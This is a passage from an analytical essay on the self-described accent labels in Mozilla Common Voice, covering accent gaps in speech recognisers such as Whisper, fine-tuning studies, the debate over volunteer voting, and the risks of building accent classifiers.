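A few contributors used much more technical descriptions. They mentioned the cot-caught merger or the pin-pen merger, in which the two words in each pair sound the same. Another contributor mentioned pronounced r's. A linguist could check these claims by listening to the recordings, but could hardly check "educated" that way. Only five of the 171 descriptors are of this technical kind, perhaps because few people know the terms.

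One descriptor refers to a physical change to the vocal tract, like those that surgery or disease might cause. Free text let contributors report such changes, but one entry is far too little data to train or test anything on.

### Version 13 and the 2026 accent table

Seven weeks after the preprint, Reid, in *0.2*, the release notes for an updated version of the study's code, gave the results for version 13 of the English recordings. Accents had risen from 164 to 235, links from 297 to 515, and categories from 16 to 20. (The preprint's 16 categories include three kinds of phonetic detail, which the table above combines.) The four new categories were:

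- linguistic heritage, such as where the speaker was born or had spent time
- socio-economic markers, such as "Middle Class"
- hybrid dialects, such as Hinglish, which mixes Hindi and English
- generational markers, such as "Gen Z"

The taxonomy gained four new categories in two releases, which suggests that it was still far from complete. The average number of links per accent also rose, from 3.6 to 4.4. Either people were writing longer entries, or the new accents tended to come from people who named several.

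"Hinglish" is an odd label for these recordings, because contributors read prepared English sentences aloud and can't mix in Hindi words. The label may still reflect how a contributor pronounces English.

Common Voice's own summary of the data shows little of this variety. The accent table for the March 2026 English release has 16 named accents and a row called "Other". Twelve of the names are countries (counting England, Scotland, Wales and Hong Kong) and four are larger regions. The predetermined accents in the preprint have the same 12 to 4 split, so the table seems to reproduce that fixed list.

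United States English is the largest group, with 10,918 speakers, followed by England English with 3,419 and India and South Asia with 3,011. South Atlantic, which covers the Falkland Islands and Saint Helena, has nine. Common Voice doesn't explain the "Other" row, which has 1,651 speakers, but it probably holds most of the self-described accents. If so, people who typed their own descriptions were unusually active, because speakers under "Other" averaged about 121 clips each, compared with 52 under United States English.

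The descriptions themselves are only in the data files. The Australian selection from version 24, published by Mozilla Data Collective, contains five labels that aren't on the fixed list. Under the preprint's rules, "Educated Australian Accent" would count as a register and a country, and "Queenslandish" as a region within a country. The only Australian label in the March 2026 table is "Australian English", with 941 speakers.

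### The Kiswahili test

In the preprint, Reid and Williams wrote that they didn't know whether their approach would work for languages other than English. For the October 2023 paper, they repeated the analysis on the Kiswahili recordings in version 13. In the abstract, they wrote that this demonstrated that the taxonomy "has use beyond English", but they gave no counts for either language.

The number of Kiswahili entries was probably tiny. Common Voice (2026) describes the March 2026 release for the language, which it lists as Swahili, and the contrast with English is striking:

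| March 2026 release | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 99,724 | 1,518 |
| Speakers listed under an accent | up to 23,208 (23%) | 50 (3.3%) |
| Named accents | 16, plus "Other" | none |
| Speakers listed under a variant | none | up to 189 (12%) |
| Named variants | none | 6 |

(The larger totals are upper limits, because they add up rows in which the same person may appear twice.)

The Swahili accent table has a single, unnamed row. The variants are much more informative and include standard Swahili (69 speakers), the Swahili of mainland Kenya (59) and Kingwana from the Democratic Republic of Congo (34). Swahili speakers have had a separate field for variants since 2022, so some may have entered there what an English speaker would have had to type as an accent.

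Common Voice's releases generally grow over time, so if only 50 Kiswahili speakers had given an accent by March 2026, version 13 is unlikely to have had many more three years earlier. A few dozen answers are enough to show that some of the categories also fit Kiswahili, but not which categories the language needs. A taxonomy that began with English answers could easily miss distinctions that matter to Kiswahili speakers, and so few entries would be unlikely to reveal them.

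## Using self-described accents to find and reduce bias

Kathy Reid has used Common Voice's accent labels to test Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. OpenAI had measured Whisper's accuracy by language but not by accent, so Reid ran it on the English recordings she had tagged for accent in earlier research. In a 2025 interview with the ANU School of Cybernetics, she said Whisper did poorly on Scottish accents and on many Asian accents of English. She suspected that OpenAI had trained it on too little speech with these accents, but couldn't check because the company has said little about its training data.

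Reid gave no error rates in the interview and doesn't seem to have published any since. They may appear in her thesis, as the notes to her lecture *Mozilla Common Voice* (2026) still describe her as a PhD candidate in March 2026. Until she publishes the details, others can't tell how large the gaps were or how many speakers each result is based on. The number of speakers matters especially for the Scottish result, because a few prolific contributors with bad microphones could noticeably raise the error rate. In the March 2026 release, Common Voice lists 68,091 clips of Scottish English from only 267 people, or about 255 clips each, roughly five times the average for United States English.

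### Newer measurements

Other researchers have found similar gaps. Graham and Roll (2024), in *Evaluating OpenAI's Whisper ASR*, found that Whisper recognised American English better than British or Australian English, and native accents better than non-native ones.

*Connecting the Dots*, by Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, examthe question of whether such gaps disappear as recognisers improve. They tested 16 recognisers released between October 2021 and November 2025, including three versions of Whisper. They began with 39 candidate datasets and rejected several because they lacked accent labels, the same problem that Reid and Williams had described. They kept four collections, which they divided into eight datasets.

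In each dataset, they compared a standard accent with the accent that had the highest average word error rate. The standard accent was mainstream US English, except in a British dataset, where it was Southern British English. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince*. In five of the eight datasets, the worst-recognised accent was Vietnamese, Korean or Cantonese, which fits Reid's finding about Asian accents.

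Metzger and colleagues then checked whether newer recognisers had smaller gaps. They used a rank correlation, which would be −1 if the gap shrank with every release and 0 if there were no trend. Only two datasets showed a statistically significant decline, with correlations of −0.75 and −0.60. The first was the British dataset, where the gap widened again over the last few releases. Some releases were much worse than earlier ones. On one list of short sentences, Meta's MMS, a recogniser built to cover over 1,000 languages, had an error rate 65 points higher than an earlier Whisper model for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language.

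The test could easily have missed a moderate decline in the other six gaps, because with only 16 recognisers, a correlation weaker than about −0.5 would not count as significant. The recognisers also came from different companies with different aims, and someone who picks the best one today may see smaller gaps than the averages suggest. Some accents have very few speakers, with only four per accent in one collection. But the study is good evidence against assuming that larger models will fix the problem without anyone working on it.

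Metzger and colleagues blame the way developers test their products. They counted 61 evaluations on English datasets in the technical reports for these recognisers, and only 12 used a dataset designed with varied accents in mind. A developer who never tests a recogniser on Nkore-accented English can make it much worse at recognising that accent without noticing.

In *Adapting Whisper for Regional Dialects* (2025), Torgbi, Clayman and colleagues tested Whisper large-v3 on about five hours of calls to an advice charity in northeast Scotland and another five hours to a housing association in the southeast. They also fine-tuned one copy of the model on 47 hours of the charity's calls and another on 46 hours of the housing association's. They then tested all three models on recordings of people from the British Isles reading aloud.

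| Model | Read speech | Advice charity calls | Housing association calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Whisper | 3.64% | 33.6% | 22.2% |
| Fine-tuned on advice charity calls | 3.98% | 24.0% | 20.8% |
| Fine-tuned on housing association calls | 3.97% | 30.8% | 17.3% |

Whisper got a third of the words wrong in the charity's calls, but accent does not account for all of these errors. Telephone sound is poor, callers interrupt and correct themselves, and they may use Scottish words as well as Scottish pronunciation. Whisper did better on the read recordings, which also include Scottish speakers, so accent is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference. OpenAI may also have trained Whisper on those recordings, which would inflate its score on them.

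Fine-tuning on calls from the same organisation removed between a fifth and just over a quarter of the errors. Fine-tuning on calls from the other organisation removed only 6% to 8%. The models may have learned the local accent, but they could also have learned the organisation's usual topics and the transcribers' habits. One sign of this is that the model trained on the charity's calls, which included legal advice, transcribed "making a phone call to Courtney" as "making a phone call to court name".

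### The Australian subset

Reid applied the same method to Australian English in her "en-AU" selection from Common Voice. Her January 2026 tutorial was for people who run Home Assistant, open source home automation software, on their own equipment. Many use a version of Whisper, and small devices often need its smaller, less accurate models. Reid planned to have participants fine-tune a model on the Australian recordings, try it on their own voices and convert it for use at home.

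Reid made the selection by deciding which accent labels in version 24 were Australian and keeping the clips with those labels. Mozilla Data Collective lists the result as 55,673 clips lasting "approximately 4.68 minutes" in total, which would be five thousandths of a second per clip. English clips in the March 2026 release last 5.27 seconds on average, and at that length the selection would run to about 81 hours. The real total is probably 4,680 minutes, or 78 hours, with the error coming from an extra division by 1,000 when converting from milliseconds.

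The correction matters because 4.68 minutes would be useless for fine-tuning, while 78 hours is more than Torgbi and colleagues used for either of their Scottish models. The main advantage of the broad grouping is that it provides this much data. The 78 hours come from about 700 speakers, an average of less than seven minutes each, so a model trained only on a single "Queenslandish" speaker would have very little to learn from. Pooling the six labels also includes people who typed "Educated Australian Accent" or "South Australia", whom a search for the standard label, "Australian English", could miss.

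The file keeps the original labels, but the model is trained only on the audio and the text. If nearly all the speakers have a general Australian accent, the model will mostly adapt to them. Suppose these speakers account for 98% of the test words, and fine-tuning lowers their error rate from 10% to 8% but raises everyone else's from 10% to 20%. The overall rate still falls to about 8.2%, so a developer who looks only at that figure won't see that the model got worse for the other speakers.

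The original labels make it possible to check for this, but only where there are enough speakers. None of the six labels mentions another language, a migrant background or Aboriginal English, so a Vietnamese Australian is in the selection only if they described their accent with one of them.

Mozilla Data Collective also warns users that the recordings don't cover Australian vocabulary. A model fine-tuned on them may get better at recognising Australian vowels but still fail to recognise words like "servo".

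Reid has not published error rates from before and after the fine-tuning, and trying a model on the voices in one room is only a rough check. A proper test would use only speakers with no clips in the training data, because training on a voice can improve a model's results for that voice. It would also include other accents, because both Scottish models became slightly worse on the read recordings.

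### Does voting remove accented speech?

The volunteers who vote on whether clips match their sentences may also affect any selection from Common Voice. As Salsman argued in *Bias against accented speech from voting instead of transcribing*, a 2023 discussion on Mozilla's forum, most volunteers aren't trained to distinguish an unfamiliar accent from a mistake, so they may reject good recordings even when they try to follow the rules. A vote also covers the whole clip, so users of the data can't tell which word caused a rejection. Salsman wanted listeners to type what they heard instead of voting.

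Mozilla answered that the vote concerns recording quality and correct wording, and that anyone who rejects a clip because of its accent is breaking the project's guidelines. Several people review each clip, which reduces the effect of individual mistakes, and Mozilla also publishes the rejected clips. It added that transcription has its own drawback, because volunteers must be able to write the language in a standard form. Mozilla planned to try transcription in a new collection of spontaneous speech.

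The first part of this answer doesn't address the complaint that volunteers can't reliably follow the guidelines. Extra reviewers help when mistakes are random, but not when most listeners find the same accent hard to understand. Publishing the rejected clips helps researchers more than speakers, because Common Voice builds its standard training and test sets from approved clips. In the March 2026 English release, volunteers had rejected 310,527 clips, about 12% of the total. Reid and Williams's analysis also began with approved clips, so it would have missed anyone whose recordings had all been rejected.

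Neither side offered figures. Mozilla asked Salsman for quantitative evidence, and one participant suggested counting how many of a random sample of rejected clips had been rejected for accent. That would be worth doing, but comparing rejection rates between accents would be a quicker first step, since the data files contain both votes and accent labels. A higher rate for one accent could still have other causes, such as poor microphones or reading mistakes, so somebody would also need to listen to a sample of clips.

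Mozilla later tried transcription. Common Voice's *Release live* reports that about 40% of the recordings in version 4.0 of the spontaneous speech collection still need checking, compared with about 25% of the read ones. In *SpS. Questions and Problems in English Dataset*, a volunteer who had tried to transcribe the English clips complained that many were in other languages and that the guidelines didn't explain what to do with them. Mozilla has not published a comparison showing whether transcription is fairer to accented speakers.

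Salsman also claimed that model builders could do nothing with the accent information Common Voice collects. Reid's Australian selection is a clear counterexample.

### What Reid and Williams proposed

In their preprint, Reid and Williams suggested that Mozilla could invite contributors to describe themselves under separate headings, such as region, first or other language, and strength of accent. Answers such as "mild" would then be much more useful, because the form would ask everyone about strength. Mozilla has not adopted the idea. The March 2026 English files still have a single accent field and no separate fields for strength or first language.

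They also wanted standard codes for accents that span more than one country, such as European English. The English accent table still uses Common Voice's own codes, including "england" and the misspelled "southatlandtic". There has been more progress with variants. For Swahili, Common Voice has codes such as "sw-baratz", for the Swahili of mainland Tanzania, and "sw-sanifu", for the standard Swahili of East Africa. The "sw-sanifu" code covers more than one country, but it describes a form of the language, not an accent.

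A third proposal was to use the richer labels in bias corpora, which are sets of recordings chosen to test whether a recogniser works equally well for different groups. In the abstract of the October 2023 paper, Reid and Williams invited others to use their taxonomy for this. Reid's Whisper test comes closest to doing so. Metzger and colleagues cite the paper only as evidence that US English dominates Common Voice, and they used other datasets for their own tests.

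Such test sets will be hard to build because many of the descriptions come from only a few speakers. Covering all the taxonomy's categories would require many more people to supply the information, which is a good reason to start with the separate headings.

Reid and Williams also suggest, as a next step, labeling existing datasets using the taxonomy, which they call "ethically challenging". Labeling a large dataset whose speakers can't be asked about their accents would probably require automatic accent identification software, which also has other uses.

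### The risk of accent classifiers

An accent classifier is a program that predicts a speaker's accent from a recording. Reid and Williams warn in the preprint that detailed accent data makes these programs easier to build. Police could use them to pick out suspects in advance, which Reid and Williams say was the main motive for recent research on Turkish accents. Call centres already use software to judge callers' emotions, and could also use accents to infer their class or education. Reid and Williams also mention that a public service could use accent classifiers to help migrants by moving them up the queue.

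Reid returned to the subject in the 2025 interview. She described a paper in which a Turkish government department used accents to work out where immigrants had come from, and imagined Services Australia, which pays welfare benefits, detecting its callers' accents. She thought the risk was getting too little attention.

In the preprint, Reid and Williams nevertheless conclude that the benefit of checking speech recognisers for bias outweighs the possible misuse. They call this a utilitarian view, meaning that they judge the labels by their overall consequences. They don't estimate how likely or serious either outcome is, so those estimates have to come from other evidence.

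In *CommonAccent* (2023), Zuluaga-Gomez, Ahmed and colleagues trained accent classifiers on Common Voice a few months after the preprint appeared. For English, they used about 93,500 clips, or 154 hours, covering 16 accents. The best model identified the correct accent for 97.1% of the test clips. They published the models and training instructions.

That figure probably overstates how well the classifier would do on new speakers. Zuluaga-Gomez and colleagues pooled all the labelled clips and divided them again, with at most 100 clips per accent in the test set, and they don't mention keeping each speaker's clips in only one part. If someone's clips appear in both the training and test sets, the model can score well by recognising the voice rather than the accent. In other languages, accuracy was 75.5% for four German accents and 68.5% for six Spanish ones. For Italian, it was 99% on the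 test set but only 76.1% on a second set of held-out clips.

The stated aim was to make speech recognition more inclusive, because a recogniser can make fewer mistakes when given the speaker's accent. But part of the funding came from ROXANNE, a European Union project that developed speech, text and network analysis for fighting organised crime. This shows that the interest in policing was real, but not that any police force used the classifier.

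The English labels came from version 7 of Common Voice, which Mozilla released before contributors could type their own descriptions. The old fixed list was already enough to train a classifier, so keeping it would not have prevented misuse, which partly supports Reid and Williams's case. But a classifier that can only identify "Australian English" reveals little about a caller to Services Australia, who is probably Australian anyway. One that could distinguish "educated" or "non-native" speakers would be far more useful for discrimination, and free text adds labels like these. They are currently too rare to train on, but collecting enough of them for good bias tests would also make such a classifier easier to build.

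But the two uses don't need the same amount of data. Zuluaga-Gomez and colleagues trained on 154 hours of English, while the Scottish researchers tested Whisper on about ten hours of calls. Mozilla could therefore publish detailed labels for a modest test set and either keep the rest private or release them only to people who agree not to build classifiers. Its current terms forbid identifying speakers and resharing the dataset, but they don't forbid training an accent classifier. New rules would come too late for labels that people have already downloaded.

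The benefit also depends on developers running the tests, and Metzger and colleagues found that developers seldom use datasets meant to cover varied accents. If nobody uses the labels for testing, they can still be misused, but they don't provide the benefit that was supposed to justify that risk.

Reid and Williams add that Common Voice contributors know what their recordings are for and choose their own labels, which gives them more control than people whom researchers label without asking. This is a fair defence of how Common Voice treats its volunteers, but it doesn't cover a migrant whose accent a government computer classifies over the phone and who may never have contributed to the project.
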